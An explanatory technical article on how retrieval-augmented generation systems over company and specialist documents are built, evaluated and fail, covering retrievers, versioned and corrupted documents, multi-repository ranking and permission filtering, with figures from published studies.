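# Retrieval-augmented generation over company and specialist documents: how custom retrievers, generators and prompts cause failures

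## What a company builds when it puts a language model over its own documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies adopted the method so that staff and customers could ask questions about internal documents in ordinary language. A general-purpose model's training data doesn't include a firm's leave policy or service contracts, and it ends at some date. When asked a question closed-book, meaning without any retrieved passages, the model can guess or decline to answer.

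The main alternative to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on the firm's own material. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) compare the two from an engineering perspective in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. Fine-tuning puts the data inside the model, so the firm has to work out who may see what, and it must train again whenever the data or the underlying model changes. RAG keeps the documents outside the model, so the firm can update them and control which passages each user can reach. A firm can also combine the two methods, and many do.

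### From the question to a cited answer

At a hypothetical company, a part-time employee asks the chatbot, "How many days of unused leave can I carry into next year, and who has to approve it?" Under the current leave policy, full-time staff can carry over ten days and part-time staff five. A separate section requires the head of department's approval. A 2021 handbook that nobody deleted lists eight days for everyone.

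Before anyone asks a question, software splits the corpus (the document collection that the system searches) into passages, also called chunks, because whole documents are too long and cover too many subjects to match against one question. Chong (2026), in *Three Sides of Retrieval*, describes a production system for personnel, procurement and travel rules that uses passages of 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each passage overlaps the next by 64 tokens, so most sentences that fall on a cut still appear whole in at least one passage. Each passage also includes the headings it appeared under in the original document. The system then indexes the passages, usually in two ways.

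A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. The standard scoring rule is BM25, which adds up, over the words *w* of the question,

IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*L*avg)).

IDF(*w*) is large for words that are rare in the corpus, *f* is how often the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *L*avg is the average passage length. The constant *k* controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how heavily the formula penalizes long passages. A passage containing "carry" and "leave" scores well on the employee's question, while one that states the same rule in other words ("entitlement not taken rolls over") scores almost nothing.

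Embedding search handles that case. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in Chong's system), so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is highest when they point in the same direction. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (Nikishina, Sevgili and colleagues, 2024) uses the field's usual terms, sparse-vector retrieval for BM25 and its relatives and dense-vector retrieval for embeddings.

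Embeddings are weak at matching names. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three internal chatbots built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that vector databases matched the names of people, places and companies poorly. It also reports that adding keyword search improved relevance and coverage, but gives no figures. Running both searches and merging the results is called hybrid search. One common merging rule ignores the raw scores, which are on different scales, and adds 1/(60 + rank) to a passage's score for each list in which it appears. Plain keyword search is still widely used. In *The State of Search & AI 2026* (2026), a survey by Elastic, which sells search software, 82% of respondents' organisations used it, compared with 52% for hybrid search and 39% for semantic search. Those figures cover all search,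 not only search that feeds a language model.

The system then reranks the passages it found. The embedding model computed each passage's vector before the employee typed the question, so it could not take the question's words, such as "part-time" or "approve", into account. The usual reranker is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. This is too slow for a whole corpus but fast enough for the few dozen passages that the first search returned. From here on, "retriever" means all the components that rank passages for a question, including the reranker.

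The system then assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions on role, format, sources and when to refuse), the top few passages, which form the context, and the question. The language model, called the generator, writes the answer. Akkiraju and colleagues recommend building citation links from the stored source of each passage instead of relying on the model to produce them. A link built that way leads to a real document, but the document may not support the sentence beside it.

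Working systems add further steps. Some rewrite the question first. Barnett and colleagues built a tutor for students in which a language model used the earlier conversation to turn "Explain this concept further" into a query that made sense on its own. Companies also need a permission check, so that the search returns only what the person asking may read. Not all systems now follow a fixed sequence of steps from question to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats orchestration, the control of all the other stages, as a separate component alongside indexing and retrieval.

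### The three places where deployers customise

A firm can assemble all of this from stock parts. Fitting it to a sector means changing the retriever, the generator or the prompt.

A company can change the retriever by switching to a specialist embedding model, fine-tuning a general one, or using a new reranker. NVIDIA's engineers fine-tuned an embedding model for their financial chatbot and saw no significant improvement. A company can change the generator by choosing a different language model or training one further on examples from the domain. The prompt takes the least effort to change, but it is also the easiest part to damage without noticing. Akkiraju and colleagues first wrote many of their safety rules into prompts, found that not every model followed them consistently, and moved the rules into separate checks before and after the model. They also advise rerunning the full set of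 tests after every prompt change.

### Measuring the search and the answer

In the employee example, the two relevant passages in the corpus are the current carry-over limit and the approval rule. The retriever might rank the 2021 handbook first because its wording is nearly identical to the current policy, followed by a page on sick leave, then the current limit, with the approval rule in eighth place.

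Recall@*k* is the share of relevant passages that appear among the top *k* results. Here recall@5 is 1/2 and recall@10 is 1. If the system passes only five passages to the generator, the half of the question about approval has no evidence behind it. (Some studies label a single passage per question, and then recall@*k* for one question is simply 1 or 0.)

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage for each question. Here that rank is 3, so the reciprocal rank is 1/3. If a second question's first relevant passage is ranked first, the MRR over the two questions is (1/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.67. MRR would be the same if the approval rule were missing from the results, so it is a poor measure for questions that need several passages.

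Two further measures concern the answer. Groundedness, which some papers call faithfulness, is whether the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. Correctness is whether the answer is right, whatever the passages contain. An answer can easily have one without the other. For example, "eight days" is grounded in the old handbook but wrong, while "five days" is right but ungrounded if the generator never received the current policy. The grader can be a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge. Some methods grade each claim separately instead of the whole answer. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "context recall", "query accuracy" and "factual consistency" for much the same measures.

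Together these measures sort wrong answers into three classes, following a scheme that Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, devised for legal questions. A hallucination is an answer that the retrieved passages do not support. A retrieval error is an answer that the passages support but that is wrong, where the right passage never arrived. A reasoning error is also supported and wrong, but with the right passage in hand. Applied to the number of days:

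| What the generator received | Answer | Supported? | Correct? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave page only | "Twelve days" | No | No | Hallucination |
| Sick-leave page only | "Five days" | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| 2021 handbook only | "Eight days" | Yes | No | Retrieval error |
| Current policy | "Full-time staff may carry over ten days" | Yes | No | Reasoning error |
| Current policy | "Five days" | Yes | Yes | None |

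The grader checks for support first, so a correct guess without support counts as a failure, since the employee cannot check it. The "twelve days" answer counts as a hallucination even though the search had already failed, so the number of hallucinations does not measure the generator's faults alone. The distinction between hallucinations and reasoning errors is also less clear than it looks in the table. If the answer had been "You may carry over ten days", a strict grader could call it unsupported, because the policy gives part-time staff five, and count it as a hallucination rather than a reasoning error.

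### What firms had built by mid-2025

Most published work on RAG tests components on public datasets. To find out how companies use RAG, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025 for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025). Each was directly involved in building a system. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than 50 staff to large companies, in fields including hotel software, medicine, banking and municipal administration.

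Ten of the 13 systems answered questions, typically for staff searching internal documents such as personnel files, support tickets or technical documentation. Two others also carried out tasks such as opening a support ticket, and one formatted contracts. The most common aim was to save time. Several interviewees chose RAG over fine-tuning because they could update the documents without retraining, and one chose it because the firm could later switch to a better language model.

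Twelve of the 13 interviewees rated their systems below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 7 means a prototype has been demonstrated in its real operating environment. A year earlier, NVIDIA already had two of its three chatbots in production. The third, which searched about 500 million documents, was still in early testing.

Interviewees also gave each of twelve requirements a score out of ten. Data protection averaged 8.9, answer quality 8.7 and security 8.5, while ethics and bias came last at 5.6. One interviewee gave quality a 3 because that system was a small step in a larger process that could discard bad output. Most gave speed a low score, and some had put off considering cost or scale until after the pilot. These seem to be the priorities of teams that have not yet opened their systems to many users, and they may well change once the teams do.

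Preparing the data was a main difficulty, because it was scattered across systems and stored in PDFs, images and other formats. Five interviewees said they had trouble restricting which documents each user or project could see. Others could not tell whether two records concerned the same person, or found one abbreviation with several meanings. To resolve such ambiguities, one firm replaced its vector database with a knowledge graph, which stores entities and the links between them. Later in the pipeline, interviewees struggled to choose a passage size, and one warned that a slight change to the system prompt could disrupt the whole system.

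Eight interviewees described checking answers manually, sometimes against a fixed list of questions and sometimes with thumbs-up buttons for users. Most relied on their own experience rather than defined metrics. Only two had automated evaluation. One could do so because the system's output was either right or wrong and old queries served as the test set; the other used an LLM judge for qualities such as accuracy and tone. Brehme and colleagues suspect that automation is rare because firms lack test questions for their own domains, which take a lot of work to write and soon go out of date.

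The study cannot show how common anything is, because its thirteen participants were mostly in Europe and found through the researchers' own contacts. Its maturity figure is also now a year and a half old. Its account of data preparation is less dated. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026), a September 2026 article in the trade outlet VentureBeat, still attributes most of the engineering work to conflicting or outdated documents, scanned PDFs and differing permissions. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses the study's requirements as the main basis for a reference design. The design has a basic stage that retrieves and answers, and an enterprise stage that adds access control, content filters and monitoring.

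### The seven failure points of 2024

Barnett and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia compiled the best-known early list of what goes wrong in such systems, based on three projects. The first, Cognitive Reviewer, let doctoral students upload research papers, rank them against a research question and query them. The second, AI Tutor, answered students' questions from course documents and transcribed videos, in a pilot that began in October 2023 in a unit with 200 students. The third was a larger test that put 1,000 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset written by experts, to a system using GPT-4. The researchers then inspected by hand the answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and a sample of others. The paper lists 4,017 documents in its description of this test, but 15,000 in its introduction and conclusion.

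| Failure point | What goes wrong | Part concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing content | No document holds the answer, and the system answers anyway | Corpus |
| 2. Missed the top ranks | The answer is in the corpus but ranks below the cut-off | Retriever |
| 3. Not in context | The search finds the passage, but a later trimming step drops it | Retriever |
| 4. Not extracted | The answer is in the context and the generator misses it | Generator |
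| 5. Wrong format | The generator ignores a request for a table or list | Generator |
| 6. Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed for the person asking | Generator |
| 7. Incomplete | The answer omits material that was in the context | Generator |

The third column is a simplification. When the corpus lacks the answer to a question (a knowledge gap), no retriever can supply it, but the harm comes from a generator that answers when it should decline (abstention). Failure 4 typically arises when the context is noisy or contradictory, so the retriever or a handbook that was never deleted is partly the cause. Vague questions contribute to failure 6.

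The seven failures also do not correspond one-to-one with the three classes of error. Failure 2 is a retrieval error if the generator relies on the wrong passages it received, and a hallucination if it supplies the missing information itself. The class of Failure 3 depends on whether the evaluator checks the search results or the passages the generator received. A passage that the search found but the trimming step discarded should count as not retrieved, because the generator never had it. Answers that omit something essential are incorrect, and usually count as reasoning errors. But an answer in the wrong format can be supported and correct, in which case it falls into none of the three classes.

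Barnett and colleagues show that these failures happen but don't report how often. Two of the three projects were confidential, so outsiders can check only the biomedical examples, and the people who reviewed those were not biomedical experts. Failure 3 came largely from limits on prompt length, which matter less now. The tutor's developers were comparing contexts of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and current models accept far more.

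The system can still lose a relevant passage after the search finds it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found the passage showing that one had been sentenced to eight years, but the reranker scored it below the threshold, and the system named the other defendant, who had been sentenced to four. They argue that earlier lists of errors came from bare-bones pipelines and so missed many errors that arise before the generator starts. Their list has sixteen types of error: three from splitting documents, three from retrieval, two from reranking and eight from generation. It leaves out faults in the corpus itself, so it would not cover the problem with the 2021 handbook.

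## Preparing the documents

Researchers often test retrieval on encyclopedia text, where each article has its own subject and few articles match the same query. In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) tuned pipelines for law, finance, medicine and three other fields, but took all the documents from Wikipedia. A pipeline that does well on such articles may still do badly on a folder of leases, which closely resemble one another.

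Documents in a company folder often share most of their text. A multinational's leave policies for two countries may differ by a single number. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes non-disclosure agreements that differ only in a few details, such as party names and dates. It also describes clauses whose meaning depends on a definition much earlier in the document.

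Company documents also name things inconsistently. In Sayyad's example, a product is called "Enterprise Security Gateway" in one document, "ESG" in another and "the gateway" in a third, while its configuration limits are in a spreadsheet that the software never parsed correctly. Changing the embedding model will not recover text that the parser lost. Splitting documents into passages can separate a table from the paragraph that lists its exceptions, and the search may then return the table alone.

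### Passages from the wrong document

Reuter and colleagues define document-level retrieval mismatch as the share of the top *k* passages that don't come from the document containing the answer. If a question is about one lease and four of the top five passages come from other leases, the mismatch is 80%.

They measured the mismatch on LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark of contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies that marks the exact text that answers each question. Their baseline was an ordinary setup with 500-character passages and a general-purpose embedding model. The mismatch rate was over 95% on the non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents.

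In one of their examples, the question is whether a non-disclosure agreement with a company named Evelozcity lets the other side independently develop similar information. The clause that answers it refers only to "the Recipient". Once the software separates that clause from the rest of the agreement, nothing in the passage connects it to Evelozcity, and hundreds of other agreements contain much the same words. The baseline's top result was the heading of another company's agreement.

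To restore the missing information, a language model (GPT-4o mini in this study) summarises each document in about 150 characters, and the software adds the summary to the start of each of its passages before computing the vectors. For the Evelozcity agreement, the summary named the company and the purpose of the agreement, and the search then ranked the right clause first. Across the four types of document, the mismatch fell by about half, and the search also found more of the relevant text. The method requires one model call per document.

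Much of the problem remained, however. Averaged over seven values of *k* from 1 to 64, the best configuration had a mismatch of 19% and found 42% of the relevant text. Shorter passages of 200 characters cut that recall to 23%. Passages of 800 characters raised it to 43%, but also raised the mismatch to 35%. Adding keyword search at equal weight lowered the mismatch from 19.3% to 18.5%, as one would expect when the summaries are full of names, but the share of retrieved text that was relevant also fell, from 11.0% to 9.5%.

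These averages are comparable only at the same *k*, preferably the number of passages that the generator will receive, because the lowest possible mismatch depends on *k*. For example, an agreement of 10,000 characters yields only 20 passages of 500 characters. If the system retrieves 64 passages, at least 44 must come from other documents, so the mismatch can't be lower than 69% however good the search is.

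Reuter and colleagues also expected legal expertise to improve the summaries. With two legal experts, they wrote detailed instructions for summarizing non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies, asking for whatever sets one document apart from others of its type: the parties, the definition of confidential information, the duration, the governing law. The generic summaries did better except in a few settings, such as larger passages, where the expert version was slightly ahead. In the Evelozcity example, both versions led the retriever to the right agreement, but with the expert summary the top passage was introductory boilerplate that was useless for the question.

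From a legal point of view, the expert summaries were better because they contained more of what distinguishes the agreements. The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. A small embedding model may lose some of a clause when it has to fit both the clause and a dense summary into one vector, or very specific details may match too few questions. The result comes from testing only retrieval, not generated answers, on a few types of English documents. It is a reason to try the generic prompt first, but it doesn't prove that expertise never helps.

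### Versions and amendments

If the question identifies the document, the system can also restrict the search to that document. Researchers have tested this kind of filter on successive versions of the same text. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a setting that the programming library PyTorch gained in version 2.1. When a user asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages all discuss the setting and the 2.0 page doesn't. The generator then receives a default value from a later version, although version 2.0 doesn't have the setting.

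The software test has 869 questions over 882 document versions, and the legal test has 547 questions over 355 versions of five amended UK statutes. The revised paper reports results for four generators: GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-32B. The ranges below cover all four.

| Method | Software documentation | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 34–58% correct | 21–26% correct |
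| Index organised by version | 79–87% | 65–70% |
| The same, plus an index of changes | 84–94% | 68–75% |

The version-aware systems store the document and version with every passage. A language model extracts the document and version from the question, and the system then searches only passages with those labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues built theirs on a graph database, but a plain filter on the labels did almost as well. With GPT-5.4 mini, the filter answered 85.5% of the software questions, compared with 86.1% for the graph without its index of changes and 40.5% for ordinary search. A firm can therefore get most of the benefit by adding accurate labels to the index it already has. The filter can also use other labels, such as jurisdiction, although the study tested only versions.

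Questions about changes are harder. A question such as "When did the company add this benefit?" may have no answer in any passage, because each later policy describes the benefit without saying that it is new. The full version-aware system therefore compares consecutive versions in advance and indexes a description of each difference. Without this index, about 88% of its failures on such questions in the software test were confident wrong answers rather than refusals. The method only works if the firm has kept the versions. When all but 26% of them were removed, the share of answers naming the exact version fell from 82% to 20%, although 85% still placed the change between the correct two remaining versions.

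So deleting old documents can remove information that users still need. Removing the 2021 handbook would fix the answer to the employee's question about leave, but someone disputing a balance from 2022 may need that handbook. Labelling it with the dates when it applied lets the system answer both questions, provided that the system assumes the current version when a question gives no date. We can't tell from the study how many of a firm's users ask about old versions or changes, because a language model wrote the study's questions in roughly equal numbers for each category.

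Amendments are harder to handle than complete new versions because an amendment usually replaces part of a text and leaves the rest in force. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project in which documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 all concern the grade of concrete for a station. The right answer is Grade 40 for the permanent station box, but retaining walls not attached to it may stay at Grade 30. Similarity search returns all three documents without marking which statements still apply, and keeping only the newest document may remove some that do. Someone has to produce a consolidated version or record which clause replaces which.

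### Wrong and contradictory documents

Labels don't help when the current document is wrong. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) deliberately corrupted a collection to see how much damage different faults do. They started from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, applying four types of corruption at three levels of severity: subtle, moderate and obvious.

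Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Contradiction leaves the right answer in place and adds a statement that a different answer is correct. A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps digits. What the paper calls relevance poisoning appends a few off-topic sentences. Five models then answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 evaluations: no retrieval, clean articles only, everything mixed together, and each of the twelve kinds of damage alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

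| Articles available to the search | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
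| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 42.3% without retrieval, 98.6% with clean articles and about 27% with factually corrupted ones, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option exam.

The 98.6% is an upper limit rather than an estimate of how much clean documents would help a company. The researchers made the articles from the exam questions, whereas policy manuals are not written around the questions staff will ask. Each clean article repeats the question, states which lettered option is correct and marks it with an asterisk, so a model that retrieves the article only has to copy the letter.

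The same construction explains some of the differences between types. Relevance poisoning leaves the correct answer in the article, so it could do little harm. The numeric typos also leave the correct letter in place, and the scoring counts only the letter. The table is therefore not evidence that digit errors are a minor problem in a company's documents, where the number is often the whole answer. If a scanner turns a dose of 100 mg into 10 mg, that is a factual error like any other.

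How obvious a factual error or contradiction was made little difference. For factual errors, no model's accuracy varied by more than three points across the three severities. In those conditions the search could reach only damaged articles, which is the worst case. When it could reach every version, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, yet all five models did much better than with factual errors alone. Having one correct copy among several wrong ones therefore helps, though Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B still scored slightly lower than with no retrieval.

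The section on declining to answer covers how generators react to a misleading passage. These models had probably seen the exam questions in training, so they had some knowledge to weigh against a wrong article. A model has no such knowledge of a firm's notice periods, so a wrong policy may well do more harm than the wrong articles did.

When sources conflict, the system needs a basis for preferring one. *AuthorityBench* (2026) compares ways of filtering documents before the generator receives them. Filtering by the source's authority, as estimated by a language model, improved answers more than filtering by relevance to the question or by usefulness for answering it. A company can do better by asking the department that owns a policy which document is authoritative and recording the reply as a label.

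### One ranking for several repositories

A firm may search its contracts, the relevant regulations, internal guidance and the news together. The simplest design merges all the results into one list and keeps the top few, but the scores in that list aren't really comparable. If each repository has its own BM25 index, a match on "indemnity" adds little to a document's score in a contracts archive, where the word is common, and a lot in an IT wiki, where it is rare. Cosine similarities from one embedding model share a scale, but they measure how closely a text resembles the question, and a news article in everyday language may resemble the question more than the regulation that answers it. A large repository is also more likely to have a result near the top because it holds more documents.

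When a system drafts long business documents, one kind of source can crowd out others that the draft needs. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by ranking passages separately within each repository and giving each repository a share of the context.

To do this, a language model first extracts the topics of the request, guided by an ontology (a structured list of a field's concepts and how they relate). Within a repository, a passage's score is its cosine similarity to the request plus half of a score for matching those topics. Each repository then receives a score of its own,

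0.7 × topic match + 0.1 × size + 0.2 × category bonus,

where the size term grows with the number of documents up to a cap, and the bonus goes to any repository that matches at least one topic. The software converts these scores into percentages of the available tokens. With 8,000 tokens and shares of 40, 35, 20 and 5%, the four repositories contribute up to 3,200, 2,800, 1,600 and 400 tokens, each filling its allowance from the top of its own ranking.

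The test used 100 briefs for policies, product launches, merger reviews and academic programmes. The four repositories held corporate, scientific, regulatory and market documents, and GPT-4.1 wrote every draft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each draft against a checklist of about twelve requirements, and practitioners checked the scores. Averaged over the 16 combinations of document type and field, drafts from a single global ranking scored 33%. A global ranking that also used the ontology reached 43%, and W-RAG reached 68%.

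Retrieving a higher share of relevant passages didn't always produce better drafts. For climate policies, the global ranking with the ontology retrieved slightly more relevant material than W-RAG (72% of passages against 70%), but its drafts met fewer of the requirements (68% against 76%). The retrieved passages can all be relevant and still leave out a regulation that the draft has to cite.

The experiment supports balancing sources for tasks like drafting a merger review, but it has limits. All four repositories held about 500 documents, so it didn't test whether large repositories crowd out small ones. Dhulipala and colleagues also compared their method with standard pipelines rather than heavily tuned ones. The results may not carry over from drafting to question answering, because the whole answer to a question about leave, for example, may be in one repository. Reserving space for the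 other three would then fill the context with unneeded passages, so a question-answering system would probably do better to choose the repository first.

### Access rights before or after ranking

Read permissions also differ between repositories and between documents in the same repository. A system can search everything and then drop the passages the user may not read, or it can apply the permissions during the search and rank only permitted passages.

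Removing passages that the user may not read from the search results can leave too few for the generator. Suppose the generator should receive *k* passages, and the search fetches α*k* to allow for removals. If the user may not read a share *h* of them, α*k*(1 − *h*) remain, which is fewer than *k* exactly when *h* is greater than 1 − 1/α. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) uses this condition to analyse such filters. With *k* = 5 and α = 5, the search fetches 25 passages, and if the user may not read 21 of them, only four remain. An average over all questions can hide this shortage, because an employee who may read half of the company's documents may still be barred from nearly all those about salaries.

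Filtering by permission after the search can severely reduce recall. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested this on synthetic data, fetching five times as many passages as needed. Recall@5 was 1.000 with 100 passages in the index, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The filter blocked every forbidden passage, but searches of the larger indexes returned almost no permitted ones. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoided the loss, a difference that a trial on only 100 passages would not have revealed.

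How much recall a real system loses by checking permissions after the search depends on how many forbidden passages compete with the permitted ones. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents rather than company files, found no difference in recall between checking permissions before the search and checking them after it. Each question had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 results the search retrieved. Checking permissions first did not reduce recall, and searching with no permission check put forbidden items into 82% of contexts.

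A third option is a separate index for each group of users. This needs no filter, but a passage shared by ten roles has to be stored ten times (*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, 2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate indexes only for the most sensitive material. For the rest, it recommends permission labels in the index and a second check after the search. It considers the second check insufficient on its own, because a single fault in it would expose a restricted passage to the model.

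*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries and found that realistic bugs in the application's filter leaked data in 0.2% of them, while filtering in the database leaked none. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, concludes that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. It also concludes that claims of zero leakage usually assume clean permission data, and cites a system that remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

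### When a permission filter looks like a missing document

A permission filter that works correctly causes a different problem. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* describes a search service that leaves files out of a user's results if the user lacks access to them. The results don't show that anything was left out, so the generator receives the same context as it would if the files didn't exist.

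Suppose the current leave policy is in a folder that only the personnel department can open, while the 2021 handbook is open to everyone. The part-time employee asks about unused leave, the search returns the handbook, and the system answers "eight days" with a working citation. A tester from the personnel department asks the same question and gets "five days". Engineers who look only at the employee's results may conclude that the retriever needs retraining, or that nobody indexed the new policy.

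*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that one question can cover both permitted and forbidden sources. Such questions are especially confusing. If the employee may read the carry-over limit but not the approval rule, the generator may report that the policy requires no approval. A notice that some sources were unavailable would prevent this, but it can also reveal confidential information, such as the existence of a file on a planned redundancy. A firm could show the notice for ordinary material and hide it for the most sensitive material.

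Permissions can also be out of date when a user searches. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a design that copies each document's permissions into the index when it ingests the document. Amazon's Bedrock service also works out a user's groups from data collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Until the next update, someone who has just joined a team may therefore be unable to find its documents, and someone who has left may still see them. A failure to evaluate permissions is easier to notice, because Microsoft's service then returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

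### Checks before indexing

Before tuning a retriever, a firm can check for most of these faults by running an off-the-shelf search tool on a sample of its files.

1. Take several files of each type, including scans and spreadsheets, and compare the extracted text with the original. Search the extracted text for a figure that appears only inside a table.
2. Count exact and near-exact copies. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), which describes a design for company servers, calls repeated information across documents "surprisingly common", and five copies of one page can fill a five-passage context. Before removing a copy, check whether it has different access rights from the one that stays.
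3. Record each document's owner, version, jurisdiction and dates in force, and what has replaced it. Attach these labels to every passage. Documents that nobody will claim should stay out of the index until someone does.
4. List the acronyms and alternative names for products, departments and forms. Search for each under every name, and look for acronyms with two meanings.
5. For each family of near-identical documents, write about twenty questions that each name one document. Calculate the document-level mismatch at the number of passages that the generator will receive. If it is high, try short generic summaries or a filter on the document's name.
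6. Take the questions that staff ask most often and find every passage that answers them. Where the passages disagree, have the owner correct or withdraw one. Where there are none, add a document or keep the question as a test of abstention, since missing documents led to confident errors in a study of AI-policy questions that the next section describes.
7. Choose real accounts in several roles and compare what each can open in the original system with what the search returns. Then have an authorised tester run the same questions with no permission filter. If the right passage appears only in that second run, the document is there and the permissions are hiding it. Repeat the test after someone changes teams.

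## Choosing or training the retriever

A firm can use a general embedding model off the shelf, buy one built for its sector, or fine-tune one on its own documents. The general model costs least, so the others are worth choosing only if they retrieve better. The sector model needs no training data from the firm. Fine-tuning can teach a model the firm's private vocabulary, but it requires example questions, a test set and usually re-embedding the whole corpus.

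The evidence on whether specialising the retriever helps is mixed. On a set of criminal-law questions, a legal embedding model raised the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points compared with general ones. On questions about AI policy, fine-tuning a retriever improved some search scores but not the answers.

### General models and leaderboard ranks

Many buyers start from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public leaderboard that ranks embedding models on many general tasks. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well those rankings matched retrieval performance on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. For each field, it used a language model to write 500 questions, with each question based on a single passage, and measured recall@10 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

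A model's rank on the general leaderboard did not reliably predict its performance in these fields. Google's Gemini Embedding 001, ranked third at the time, did worse than other models. BGE-M3, an open model ranked much lower, did about as well as the smallest Qwen3 embedding model. The Qwen3 family as a whole did justify its high rank, so the leaderboard can still help in drawing up a shortlist. Size was also a poor guide, since the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched or beat the one with 8 billion.

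The models' ranking also changed from subject to subject. Most models had lower recall on cybersecurity than on the other two subjects, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models did much better there. Small differences are hard to trust because of how the test split and scored the text. Passages of up to 800 tokens overlapped by 400, so much of the text appeared in two passages, but a model got no credit for finding the neighbour of the labelled passage.

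*SHELF* (2026) cites a similar result in finance, where a model's rank on general benchmarks did not reliably predict its rank on a finance benchmark. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) shows the same pattern with an assistant for the technical support team of a Romanian government agency. On 300 held-out support tickets in Romanian, BGE-M3, released in 2024, had a recall@10 of 0.663. Two newer models, EmbeddingGemma and the small Qwen3 model, scored lower, at 0.627 and 0.580. The same Qwen3 model had roughly tied with BGE-M3 in Gao and colleagues' tests.

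### Buying a specialist model

The best evidence for buying a specialist retriever comes from the legal benchmark that also supplied the three classes of error. Butler and Butler split a reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages, sampled passages at random and wrote 100 questions that each needed one of those passages to answer. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two generators in the same basic pipeline, so they could separate the effect of the retriever from that of the generator.

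| Embedding model | Labelled passage retrieved | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 | Grounded with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (legal) | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (general) | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (general) | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Averaged over the two generators, correctness was 94% with the legal embedder and 76.5% and 74% with the two general embedders. Switching generators changed correctness by only 1.6 points on average, which could be due to chance, but it had a larger effect on groundedness. GPT-5.2's groundedness was 9 or 10 points lower than Gemini's with either general embedder, and the difference disappeared with the legal one. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more likely to add unsupported material when the passages were poor.

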